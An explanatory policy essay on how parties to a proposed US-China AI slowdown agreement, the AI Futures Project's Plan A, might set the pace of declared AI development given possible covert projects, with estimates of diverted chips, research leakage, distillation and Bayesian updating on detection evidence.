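# Setting the pace of AI development under an international agreement when others may have covert projects

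## The proposed agreements and the problem of covert projects

An international agreement to slow AI development would be a form of arms control. The parties, which in most proposals would at first be the United States and China, would limit how quickly their most capable AI systems improve and let each other check that they are complying. No such agreement is in force. Proponents fear that AI companies will build systems that nobody can control, or that give their owners overwhelming power, well before anyone knows how to prevent either outcome. The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Its central recommendation, as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026), is a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China.

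The main practical obstacle is cheating. A government could sign the agreement, open its known data centres to inspectors, and keep a second project running elsewhere. A covert project is an AI development effort that a party to the agreement, or an actor it shelters, hides from the other parties. A declared project is one that its owner discloses and opens to the agreement's checks. The parties control only the declared projects, and their central decision is how fast the most capable declared systems may improve. They have to set this pace without knowing whether a covert project exists.

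### What drives AI progress, and what an agreement could limit

AI developers train a model by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips. More chips have generally meant more capable models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the speed of AI progress depends heavily on the amount of computing power in the world. Algorithms, the methods of training, also matter because a better method produces the same capability with fewer chips.

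The newest input is AI itself. Kokotajlo said in an August interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that AI systems already write large amounts of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, though they have not fully automated the research. If they did, each generation of systems could help build the next one faster. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and they call a very rapid version an intelligence explosion. It could eventually lead to superintelligence, which Kokotajlo defined as AI that is better than the best humans at everything while also being faster and cheaper.

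An agreement could limit chips, training runs, the capability of the finished systems, or research. Chips are the easiest of these to police. The blog post *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) notes that only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, all within reach of the US or Chinese government. (Its author, Scott Alexander, wrote some of the scenario's text but speaks for himself in the post.) Most existing chips are in data centres that each use as much electricity as a small city, which makes them hard to hide.

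Limits on training are a little harder, because the same chips that train a model can also run it for customers. The parties could restrict data centres to running finished models, and Kokotajlo wants engineers to develop kits that would limit existing hardware to that use. A milder rule on his list would require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and development.

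A capability ceiling is the highest level of AI capability that the agreement allows at a given time. It directly limits what people worry about, and the parties can raise it in steps, but it only works if someone can measure capability reliably.

Research is the hardest to limit because ideas are easy to share. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one critic argued that rules for giant data centres would not be enough, because researchers might publish an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware could run a superhuman system. The critic wanted legal penalties for spreading advanced AI knowledge, and Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. One of the plan's authors was open to this if the political will appeared, but worried that limits on speech would leave the public less able to judge AI risks. Another participant raised what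 seems to be the more serious problem. If officials from both countries watched such a discovery happen, both governments would have the algorithm and could run it in secret, so restricting knowledge to governments would not stop their own covert projects.

### Why no pace is obviously right

Suppose two states, A and B, have agreed to slow AI development. One unit of AI progress is what the leading companies used to achieve in a year, and AI becomes dangerous five units above today's level. A suspects B of running a covert project that is three units behind the declared projects and advancing half a unit a year using hidden chips. These numbers are illustrative.

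If both states let their declared projects advance by a quarter of a unit a year, those projects have 20 years for safety work before they reach the dangerous level. But the covert project catches up with them in year 12 and reaches that level in year 16, with no outsider checking what it builds. At the old pace of one unit a year, the covert project never comes close to catching up, but the declared projects reach the dangerous level in year 5, just as they would have without an agreement.

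If the covert project is also gaining half a unit a year, then half a unit a year seems like the right pace for the declared projects. It gives them ten years for safety work and keeps their lead over the covert project at three units. But A cannot see the covert project. If that project is gaining 0.8 units a year, it reaches the dangerous level in year 10, at the same time as the declared projects. If it does not exist, A and B could have taken the full 20 years, and they gave up ten of them because of a suspicion. B has the same worry about A.

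Leakage makes this worse. It is the share of the declared projects' progress that a covert project can obtain and use, whether through theft or by reading what the declared projects publish. When the declared projects speed up, leakage speeds up the covert project too, so accelerating adds less safety than it would if nothing leaked. The states might still adopt a responsive rule, which changes the pace as the estimated risk from covert projects changes, but the accuracy of those estimates would limit how well the rule works.

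### Plan A in outline

The AI Futures Project became widely known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a forecast in which companies automate AI research and lose control of the result. Plan A has the same year-by-year format but is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, the American government makes the choices the authors want it to make, while other countries act in their own interest and cheat when it benefits them. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in this scenario, but joint action by the United States and China delays it to 2040.

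The 2030 date assumes there is no deal, and not all the authors share it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it is the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the project, and that he himself expects superintelligence sooner. His median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. If he is right, there is very little time left to negotiate an agreement.

In the story, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that does not stop the race. AI is the dominant issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the new administration then seeks a deal with China. Both countries declare their computing power and pause new training runs while they negotiate permanent rules. They take joint control of the new chip supply, trace existing chips, and move them into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may inspect. Alexander reports that the monitoring technology would take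 a year or two to get ready. Rodriguez and Cox report the authors' estimate that the first hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

Training resumes in the early 2030s under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise together and at the same rate. Private companies still build and sell the models. In the mid-2030s the parties pause again when systems roughly match the best human experts. They keep these systems inside heavily guarded data centres and put huge numbers of them to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. The parties go on to superintelligence only after that work has succeeded, around 2040 in the story. If it doesn't succeed, the plan allows the second pause to continue indefinitely.

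Alexander wants AI development to continue between the pauses because going too slowly carries three dangers, which he ranks. The first is deal breakdown, the collapse or serious decay of the agreement, after which the parties may race again. The second is covert projects, in which a cheating state could use the chips that inspectors never find, about 1.5% of the total by his account. The third is that chips and algorithms keep improving, so a dangerous system may eventually need no more hardware than a university owns, and then no inspection regime would work. Because all these dangers grow with time, he wants the agreement to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

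In the comments under Mowshowitz (2026), *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a reply defending the plan gave about a 10% chance that a covert project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or badly degrade by then. These are modelled guesses about a hypothetical treaty, but if they are even roughly right, a pace that protects against covert projects while weakening the agreement would be a bad trade.

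Plan A also calls for near-total openness about research. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. Openness lets outsiders check safety work and lets lagging companies catch up, but it also gives covert teams the declared projects' methods. To partly offset this, the parties would hold back algorithmic progress and have declared projects advance mostly by adding chips, because a covert team cannot copy a data centre the way it can copy a method.

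Several objections concern the plan's basic assumptions. Mitchell Porter, another commenter, doubts that any regulations would let the world run millions of expert-level AI systems for years without losing control of them. If he is right, the mid-2030s resting point is too high, and the range of safe paces is narrower than the plan implies. Others question whether China would sign. Alexander thinks it might, because China is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reports the opposite worry, that China would accept equality but not a deal that locked in American superiority, while the United States would insist on staying ahead. He expects a bargain to be difficult, though he points out that many agreements looked impossible before they were signed. He also concedes that anyone who does not expect superintelligence soon should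 oppose the plan.

Rodriguez and Cox, who interviewed Kokotajlo in late July 2026, report that Plan A's authors put the probability of the plan, or something like it, at 5–20%. Kokotajlo adds that even with Plan A in place, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He has also changed his mind about the order of events and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, partly because Chinese progress draws so heavily on American progress that a US slowdown also slows China.

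Proposals to halt development go further. Under Plan S, for shutdown, the parties would stop making frontier systems more capable and would resume, if ever, only after years of preparation. The authors accept that Plan S might be better than Plan A, but they prefer gradual scaling because they expect any agreement to weaken over time.

### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have so far agreed only to talk. The clearest demand for control over the pace came in a letter that about 1,000 AI company employees signed in July 2026, shortly after Plan A appeared. Kokotajlo, paraphrasing the letter to Lawfare, said it called for government to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate this with other governments. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it.

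The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*), and agreed to make it regular during Xi Jinping's state visit that month. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred name for AI, and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to both governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for AI incidents.

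Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to keep AI "under human control", according to the Chinese state agency's account, relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day, Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails", but he gave no details or timing. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes the trip as producing agreements to continue discussions more than concrete changes, and mentions no separate session of the dialogue.

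The most specific result concerns weapons. Bessent said both presidents want a human involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the written statements from the talks do not include this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The rivalry over chips also continued, with the US Commerce Department tightening China's access to advanced processors, including those that Chinese firms rent abroad, three days before the presidents met. In Shenzhen, Trump restated his opposition to any "globalist regulation" of AI.

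Either government could one day use an incident channel to complain about a suspected covert project, but nothing the two have announced obliges either to declare its chips, admit inspectors or hold back a training run.

The American domestic measure is voluntary as well. In September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with the White House on internal safety controls. The Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco reported in *EUA* (2026) that by early December the companies had set themselves deadlines of 31 December 2026 for internal teams and outside auditors, and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for technical controls. Having outside auditors inside American laboratories would be useful practice for a later agreement, but these auditors will not answer to any foreign government.

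Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Britain takes over the group's presidency. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to use the presidency to reach an international "compact" on AI safety at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to a Politico report cited by Enikos.gr in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Few people know what the compact would contain, and both Washington and Beijing would have to approve it.

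## Estimating how fast a covert project could advance

In the example of states A and B, the covert project gained half a unit of progress a year, but that number was only illustrative, and parties setting a real pace would need a better one. A covert project could be helped by chips that its government keeps out of the declared stock, research methods that leak from the declared projects, stolen model weights, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The AI Futures Project has made numerical estimates for the first three. Its staff say they had different intuitions about covert projects while writing Plan A and are still substantially uncertain, so the estimates are a small team's judgements, not measurements.

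### Diverted chips

Forecasters count hidden hardware in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip, so a newer, faster chip counts as several.

The main estimate comes from the covert project supplement to *Plan A*, as quoted by a commenter under the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* post on further research. The supplement estimates with 80% confidence that a Chinese effort starting a year before the agreement could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China runs the diversion well and that the United States carries out Plan A's chip-tracing policies well. If American enforcement were sloppier, the share could be larger.

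Another of the plan's authors puts the median at roughly 0.5% and thinks an American covert project could probably hide about as much, though the team has studied that case less closely. The 1.5% in Astral Codex Ten is the most that Alexander thinks China could hide. It is just above the top of the 80% interval, which normally leaves about a one-in-ten chance of a higher value, so it isn't a true maximum. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, says that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that a government could declare. According to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), news outlets reported tens to hundreds of thousands of chips smuggled in 2024, so diversion on this scale is at least physically plausible.

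The chip counts are harder to reconcile than the percentages. In the branch of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* where China cheats, the covert project has about 500,000 H100e. A reply defending that branch, posted under the plan's announcement, puts the world total at about 200 million at the start of 2029, with roughly half doing AI research and development. That gives the covert project 0.25% of the world's chips, half the median share of 0.5%. But the commenter who quoted the supplement also gave its median as 1.5 million H100e, which would be 0.75% of 200 million.

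Part of the gap may come from timing, though this is an inference. The supplement gives the share at the start of the deal, and 1.5 million is exactly 0.5% of 300 million, a total the world could plausibly reach some months into 2029 if chip production keeps growing fast. The only explanation in the thread is a reply that the 1.5 million figure is "before accounting for detection", which could be why the story follows a smaller project. It seems safest to treat both 500,000 and 1.5 million as reasonable and see how much the difference matters.

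However many chips a covert project starts with, its stock would probably shrink, because the agreement puts new chips under joint control and the project would struggle to replace hardware that fails. One commenter believed that AI chips mostly break after about five years of use, but gave no source. If that is roughly right, a project that needs more than a decade would lose most of its hardware before it finished.

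### From chips to speed

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems do the research, and they run on the same kind of chips that their experiments use. A project with fewer chips can run fewer AI researchers and fewer experiments. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that having a tenth of the computing power for research makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. It attributes most of the uncertainty to not knowing how fast software is improving today.

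The slowdown is smaller than the cut in chips, presumably because a project short of hardware drops its least useful experiments first and tests more of its ideas on small models.

The estimate is for a tenfold cut in compute, but the covert project in the scenario faces a much larger one. It has 500,000 H100e, whereas about 100 million would be doing AI research without a deal. This 200-fold cut is equivalent to about 2.3 tenfold cuts, because 10 to the power of 2.3 is roughly 200. If each tenfold cut makes research six times slower, the total slowdown is 6 to the power of 2.3, or about 62, so the covert project would need about 62 years to do research that would have taken the industry one year. The total slowdown is about 18 if each tenfold cut makes research 3.5 times slower, and about 120 if each makes it 8 times slower.

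The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of hidden hardware.

| Hidden stock (H100e) | Share of 200 million | Compute relative to 100 million | Times slower (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 500 times less | 126 (29–274) |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 200 times less | 62 (18–120) |
| 1 million | 0.5% | 100 times less | 36 (12–64) |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 67 times less | 26 (10–44) |
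| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 36 times less | 16 (7–25) |

Tripling a project's chips from 500,000 to 1.5 million H100e makes it about 2.4 times faster, so the discrepancy over the median matters. In every row, the uncertainty about how chips translate into speed is larger than this 2.4-fold difference.

The slowdown of 62 may be too high. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader was baffled by the dates in the cheating branch. As this reader understood the scenario, the parties pause in early 2030, about one year's work short of superintelligence, but the covert project doesn't get there until about 2044. A defender of the scenario replied that the delay was due to the shortage of chips and did not dispute the dates. Taking fourteen years to do one year's work is a slowdown of 14, well below 62 and below the bottom of its range.

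The choice of comparison could explain most of this. The 100 million H100e belong to all AI companies together, and much of their work duplicates their rivals' work. The reader had in mind a year of work at a leading company's speed. Another defender of the plan estimates that a covert project would have about 30 times less computing power than the leading companies had before the deal. If that means 30 times less than each of them, the same formula gives a slowdown of 14, with a range of 6 to 22. The match is partly luck, since leaked research would also speed up the covert project in the story. Still, comparing the project with one leading company seems fairer than comparing it with the whole industry, and it makes the project's estimated speed about four times higher.

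Even with the right comparison, the formula may fail this far from the tenfold cut for which the authors made their estimate. Some experiments only work at large scale, and a project too small to run them would slow down more than the formula predicts. On the other hand, a covert project with a few hundred excellent scientists would keep having ideas however little hardware it had, so its speed wouldn't fall below some minimum. The formula also describes a period in which AI systems do most of the research. A covert project that starts with weaker systems has to get through an earlier stage first, and chips may matter more or less in that stage.

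In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker instead forecast the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete with a given reliability. In their model, more computing power improves AI directly and also helps produce better algorithms. They derive that the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of computing power, so if computing power grows half as fast, the logarithm of the time horizon also grows half as fast.

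Whitfill and his co-authors had slower corporate spending in mind, but their model also has an implication for covert projects. In it, progress depends on how quickly a project's stock of chips grows, rather than on the size of the stock, as in the AI Futures Project's relation. A hidden stock that cannot be replenished does not grow, so the model, taken literally, implies that a covert project's own progress would eventually stop, whether it began with 500,000 H100e or three times as many. But the model excludes by assumption the possibility that AI systems keep improving themselves through software alone. That possibility worries the AI Futures Project most, and the model can't be used to dismiss it.

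### Leaked algorithms and stolen weights

The estimate so far is for a covert project that has to discover everything for itself. In practice it would also learn from the declared projects, and how much it learned would depend on how open they were. The plan covers three regimes.

Plan A calls for total research transparency, which means companies publish all their training code and algorithms but keep model weights and some data secret.

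Under filtered transparency, selected auditors and researchers see the code inside an airgap, a facility with no connection to outside networks. They stay there for long periods and send out reports with the sensitive parts removed.

Under algorithmic security, the auditors also work inside an airgap but can send out almost nothing. The proposed output is a periodic one-bit signal that shows the world only whether a project is following the rules.

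One of the authors has published estimates of how much would leak under each regime.

| Regime | Algorithms and data leaked | Model weights leaked | Total progress leaked | Safety-relevant information reaching the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The totals assume that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from more computing power spent on training. A thief gets the benefit of that second half by stealing the weights, because the weights are what the training produced. Under total research transparency, half of 67% plus half of 10% comes to about 38%. (The original table labels its first column as the share "defended", but its totals only work if these are the shares that leak.)

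The even split matters because Plan A is meant to change it by having the declared projects improve mainly by adding chips. If this succeeds and only a quarter of progress comes from algorithms and data, total research transparency would leak about 24%, the same as filtered transparency does with an even split. The parties could then keep open research without the extra leakage, provided they can hold back algorithmic progress.

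Several readers doubt that regulators could slow algorithmic progress much. One argued in the AI Futures Project discussion that they would slow it by no more than a factor of two. In his hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a paper about a training dataset meant to make its AI more pleasant to use. The AI also seems to have become slightly smarter, and academics complain that the paper is too vague to reconstruct what the company did. By the time American regulators have raised this with their Indian counterparts, companies in Europe and the United States have probably copied something like it, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over something so small. This example seems quite realistic, and many small steps like this would add up.

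The authors originally hoped that economic incentives would help slow algorithmic progress. Companies that have to publish their discoveries can't profit much from them and may invest less in making them. But researchers also like to publish, so openness might attract more of them. One of the authors found this counterargument compelling and conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, according to a commenter whose podcast had featured him as a guest.

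Not all research is equally useful to a small project, which offers some protection. Companies build huge libraries of training tasks, tune their software to particular hardware, and develop methods that help only in very large training runs. A covert team may gain little from reading about this work. The AI Futures Project would like to find ways to reward research that works only at large scale, because such research would help the declared projects and almost nobody else.

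A leaked method helps a covert team train its own model, but training still takes chips and time. If the team instead steals a complete copy of the best declared system's weights, it has a finished model and catches up with the declared projects in a day. An average leakage of 10% describes this risk poorly, because the likely outcomes are no theft or a jump all the way to the frontier. After a successful theft, the covert project still needs chips to run and improve the model, so it would fall behind again if the declared projects kept advancing and nothing else leaked.

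Weights are easier to protect than ideas because the files are enormous. Alexander describes data centres where outside connections are so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. It is an open question whether governments could trust these protections, and in the scenario the declared projects resume training only once governments do.

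A covert project would also start with the model weights that some developers have released openly, which an agreement can't take back. One critic of total research transparency worried that newly published techniques could make those existing models dangerous.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains a second model to produce similar ones. This can work without the first model's weights or any knowledge of how it was built. It also saves computing power, because the second model learns from finished answers instead of finding them by trial and error.

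Distillation is a problem for Plan A because private companies keep selling access to their most capable permitted models worldwide, and a covert project could simply become a customer. The estimates of leakage have no separate entry for distillation, and the AI Futures Project lists "better ways to bound the capabilities gain from distillation" as an unsolved problem. If distillation adds much, the 38% estimate for total research transparency is too low. The estimates for the two more secretive regimes may be too low by even more, since keeping research secret doesn't hide a model's answers from paying customers.

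A covert project could also use the declared models for research. Models at the level of top human experts could write its code and design its experiments without using any hidden chips. A defender of the plan thinks this would be very hard to hide, because the companies would monitor how customers use their models. But the companies would have to recognise AI research split into thousands of ordinary-looking requests, so monitoring may work better against a careless project than a competent one.

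### How leakage changes the estimate

The effect of leakage can be measured in the units of the earlier example, where one unit is a year of progress at the leading companies' old speed. Under the most pessimistic estimate of its abilities, the covert project with 500,000 H100e is slowed by a factor of 62, so on its own it gains 1/62 of a unit a year, or about 0.016. If the declared projects advance by half a unit a year under total research transparency, the covert project can use 38% of that progress, or 0.19 units, which brings its total gain to about 0.21 units a year.

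More than nine-tenths of the covert project's progress is then borrowed. It advances at about one-fifth of the old pace, compared with 1/62 if it borrowed nothing. By the paper's formula, a project without borrowing would need about one-eighth of the industry's computing power to advance at one-fifth of the old pace, and this project has 1/200.

With the declared projects still at half a unit a year, the covert project would be about seven times slower than the old pace under filtered transparency and about 20 times slower under algorithmic security. If its own slowdown is a factor of 14, as the dates in the scenario suggest, the three figures fall to about four, five and nine. The disputed number of hidden chips therefore matters much more when research is secret than when it is open, because open research supplies most of the covert project's progress whatever hardware it has.

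Adding the progress a covert project makes itself to the progress it gains from leaks leaves some things out. Better methods and models also speed up the project's own research, so the two sources of progress should multiply each other to some extent. Leaked progress may also arrive later or be harder to use than expected, and it depends on the declared projects continuing to advance. If they stop, the covert project can finish absorbing what it has already obtained, but after that it has only its own research.

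In all these cases the covert project advances more slowly than the half unit a year assumed for states A and B. At this declared pace, it could reach that speed only with a successful theft, a great deal of distillation, or a discovery of its own that let it do much more with its chips.

### Could a better algorithm make chips irrelevant?

All of these estimates depend on the assumption that a project with very few chips stays far behind. The critic who wanted restrictions on publishing AI research thinks this assumption will fail. If someone finds an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman system on modest hardware, a project with 500,000 H100e would have far more than it needs. He cited Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects the decisive advances to come from people experimenting with small "toy" models. Byrnes thinks that once such a method is public, tens of thousands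 of actors could train a superintelligence.

The human brain is the best evidence that such an algorithm could exist. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's research post put the brain's computing power at about one petaFLOP per second, or a million billion calculations per second. He put the median covert project at 1.5 to 6 million petaFLOP per second. If its programmers could match the brain's efficiency, that project could run the equivalent of over a million people, possibly at much higher speed. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude, but even if this one is far off, the hidden chips would probably be enough for a project that had the right algorithm.

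A reply defending the plan noted that it favors adding chips over improving algorithms. The commenter then asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the methods that everyone else had agreed not to pursue. Nothing in an agreement would directly stop this, so the plan has to rely on a team with few chips making discoveries slowly.

A defender of Plan A doubted the objection because sudden improvements in architecture that work with far less than frontier levels of computing power have been rare. He added that people have long tried and failed to build brain-like systems, which suggests that building them is hard. He said he would worry more if someone showed that Plan A would greatly increase the effort put into finding such an improvement, and he allowed that advances in neuroscience might make finding one easier.

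This argument is decent for any particular year, but a covert project may have 14 years. If the chance of such a breakthrough were 1% a year (an illustrative number), the chance over the whole period would be about 13%. The past record may also be a poor guide if millions of expert-level AI systems are meanwhile working on every other scientific problem, including neuroscience.

How fast a covert project could advance depends heavily on whether important discoveries need large experiments. One supporter of the plan claimed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but gave no source. The AI Futures Project considers it an open question how much software progress would slow if large experiments were restricted. It says an agreement may need to limit total computing power if regulating algorithms isn't viable.

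A less dramatic discovery could still change the estimates. One of the plan's authors imagined a covert project with 100,000 chips making its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient over about a decade during a complete shutdown, when the declared projects would not be advancing either. If the project with 500,000 H100e made gains of that size and nobody else did, its handicap would fall from 200-fold to between 20-fold and twofold. By the plan's formula, a 20-fold handicap would make it ten times as slow as the industry used to be, and a twofold handicap would make it less than twice as slow.

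If the declared projects had the same algorithm, they would keep their advantage, since they could run it on far more chips. But a lead only helps if the declared projects can use it for something. An algorithm that lets 500,000 H100e produce a superintelligence makes the covert project dangerous even if it is still well behind. The downside of openness is also greatest in this case. If a declared company discovers such an algorithm under total research transparency, auditors and governments learn about it quickly and can respond, but the covert project also learns it from the published research.

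## Estimating the probability that a covert project exists

A covert project with 500,000 H100e could advance at about a fifth of the old pace if it had access to the declared projects' research. The weight the parties should give this threat depends on how likely such a project is. They can't observe this likelihood directly, so they need a rough initial estimate and a way to revise it as they find evidence or fail to find any.

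States also need separate estimates for projects of different sizes. A government can hide a few thousand chips in a warehouse, but it can't do much with them. A million chips are far more dangerous but harder to hide, because they need a large staff, many suppliers and as much electricity as a big power station produces. Suppose state A thinks there is a 20% chance that state B is running a covert project. If B's project would almost certainly have fewer than 10,000 chips, A has little reason to change its pace. A has much more reason to change it if the 20% includes a 5% chance of a project with a million chips.

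### A starting estimate

B runs a covert project only if its leaders want one, can equip it, and are willing to risk discovery. A can estimate the probability of each condition, assuming the previous ones hold, and multiply them. If A's estimates are 50%, 80% and 50%, the product is 20%. These numbers are illustrative, but by writing down its own estimates, A can at least see which of its beliefs most affect the result.

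B has more reason to start a covert project if it is behind, if its leaders expect superintelligence to decide who dominates the world, or if they suspect A of cheating. A's own secrecy and accusations can therefore make B more likely to cheat. B's ability to run a covert project depends largely on what it did before the agreement began. The AI Futures Project's estimate of diverted chips assumes that China starts moving them a year before the agreement, so a long public negotiation should somewhat raise A's estimate of the probability that B has a covert project.

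Fear of discovery is the condition that an agreement can change most. The online essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* borrows the idea of a "covert adversary" from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. A covert adversary wants to cheat without being caught, and it holds back if the probability of detection times the loss from discovery is greater than the gain from cheating. If B would lose three times as much from discovery as it would gain from a successful project, any chance of discovery above one in three is enough to deter it. At a detection rate of 30% a year, the cumulative chance passes one in three after a little over a year, so B would be tempted only by a project it could finish before then. Better detection therefore lowers the starting estimate of the probability that a covert project exists, as well as helping to find the projects that do exist.

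This works less well if B thinks that winning would be worth almost any loss. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, answers that leaders who understood the danger would threaten cheats with anything up to the destruction of their AI infrastructure. But a government that believed superintelligence would kill everyone would be unlikely to want to build it in secret. The governments most likely to cheat are those that don't believe this, and they may also doubt that anyone would carry out the threat.

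### Revising the estimate

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability. It compares how likely the evidence would be if a covert project existed with how likely it would be if none did. If C means that a covert project exists and E is the evidence, then

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) ÷ [P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | no C) × P(no C)]

P(C), called the prior, is the estimate before considering the evidence, and P(C | E) is the estimate after.

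Suppose A initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a covert project exists, and that inspectors have a 30% chance each year of finding a project if there is one. In 1,000 situations like this one, 200 would contain a covert project and 800 would not. Inspectors would find 60 of the 200 projects in the first year, leaving 140. After the second year 98 would remain, and after the third about 69. If A has found nothing after three years, it is in one of those 69 situations or one of the 800 without a project. The probability that a project exists is then 69 out of 869, or 7.9%.

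The calculation assumes that A knows the detection rate. Suppose A instead thinks the rate is equally likely to be 30% or 5%, because B may have a way of hiding projects that is unknown to A's inspectors. Three years without a detection would then lower the probability to 13%. The difference grows with time, because a long period without a detection mostly rules out projects that are easy to find. After ten years, A's estimate would be 0.7% if it were sure of the 30% rate, but 7% if it had this doubt.

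B could also start a new project at any time. If there is a 2% chance each year that it does, and a 30% chance each year of detecting an existing project, A's estimate of the probability that a project exists never falls below about 5%, however long A goes without detecting one.

The size of the possible project matters here too. Suppose the 20% prior consists of 15% for a small project, with a 10% chance of detection a year, and 5% for a large one, with a 40% chance. After three years without a detection, the probability of a small project falls to 12% and that of a large one to 1.2%. A party that followed only the total would see it drop from 20% to 13% and might miss that a large project, the more dangerous possibility, had become much less likely.

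An alarm raises the probability that B has a covert project. Suppose the prior is 10%, and the monitoring system catches 60% of covert projects but also raises a false alarm in 5% of cases without one. Out of 1,000 cases, 100 contain a project, and 60 of those set off the alarm. Of the 900 without a project, 45 also set it off. An alarm therefore raises the probability of a project from 10% to 60 out of 105, or about 57%, which still leaves a 43% chance that B has no covert project.

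If a second system has the same accuracy and makes its errors independently, alarms from both raise the probability to 94%. Both systems would flag 36 of the 100 projects but only about two of the 900 innocent cases. If the second system repeats the first because both rely on the same satellite photograph or the same informant, the probability stays at 57%. In practice, most pairs of alarms are partly independent, and it can be hard to find out how much.

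False alarms also accumulate. If a monitoring system has a 5% chance of raising one each year, there is about a 40% chance of at least one over a decade, even if nobody cheats. The parties should expect this and decide beforehand how to respond to an alarm.

### Counting chips

Production and sales records provide the most systematic evidence. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, partly using customer records from Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

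Public information accounts for a much smaller share of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses data on 20.2 million AI chips from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It also identified the buildings that house about 15%, though it looked only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Governments with access to sales records should do better, but no one has yet demonstrated anything close to 98.5%.

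Tracing most of the world's AI chips may also not be enough. Suppose the parties want to rule out a hidden stock of 1 million H100e. They have to account for all but 0.5% of the world's stock if it is 200 million, as Plan A assumes for early 2029, and all but 0.1% if it is a billion. Tracing 98.5% of 200 million would leave 3 million untraced.

If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, the gap in the records stays as large as it was when the agreement began, however much the world's stock of chips grows. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because production depends on so few companies. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. But China is building its own supply chain, and even a very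 small rate of loss would widen the gap. If one new chip in 1,000 disappeared on the way, growth in the stock from 200 million to a billion would add 800,000 chips to the gap.

A gap is also weak evidence that anyone is cheating. Chips break, companies go bankrupt, and clerks make mistakes, so inspectors would find a gap in almost any country. The size of the gap puts an upper limit on how large a covert project could be, but it doesn't show that one exists. The same MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100e would escape monitoring under his institute's proposed agreement, and admits that nobody really knows. The top of his range is the size of the covert project in Plan A's scenario.

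Conversely, diversion may leave traces that fall short of proof. The range for diverted chips quoted under *Additional research for Plan A* assumes only that there is no unambiguous evidence, so the United States might still see missing shipments or odd purchases. Bayes' rule is most useful for this kind of evidence, which should change the estimate without settling whether a covert project exists.

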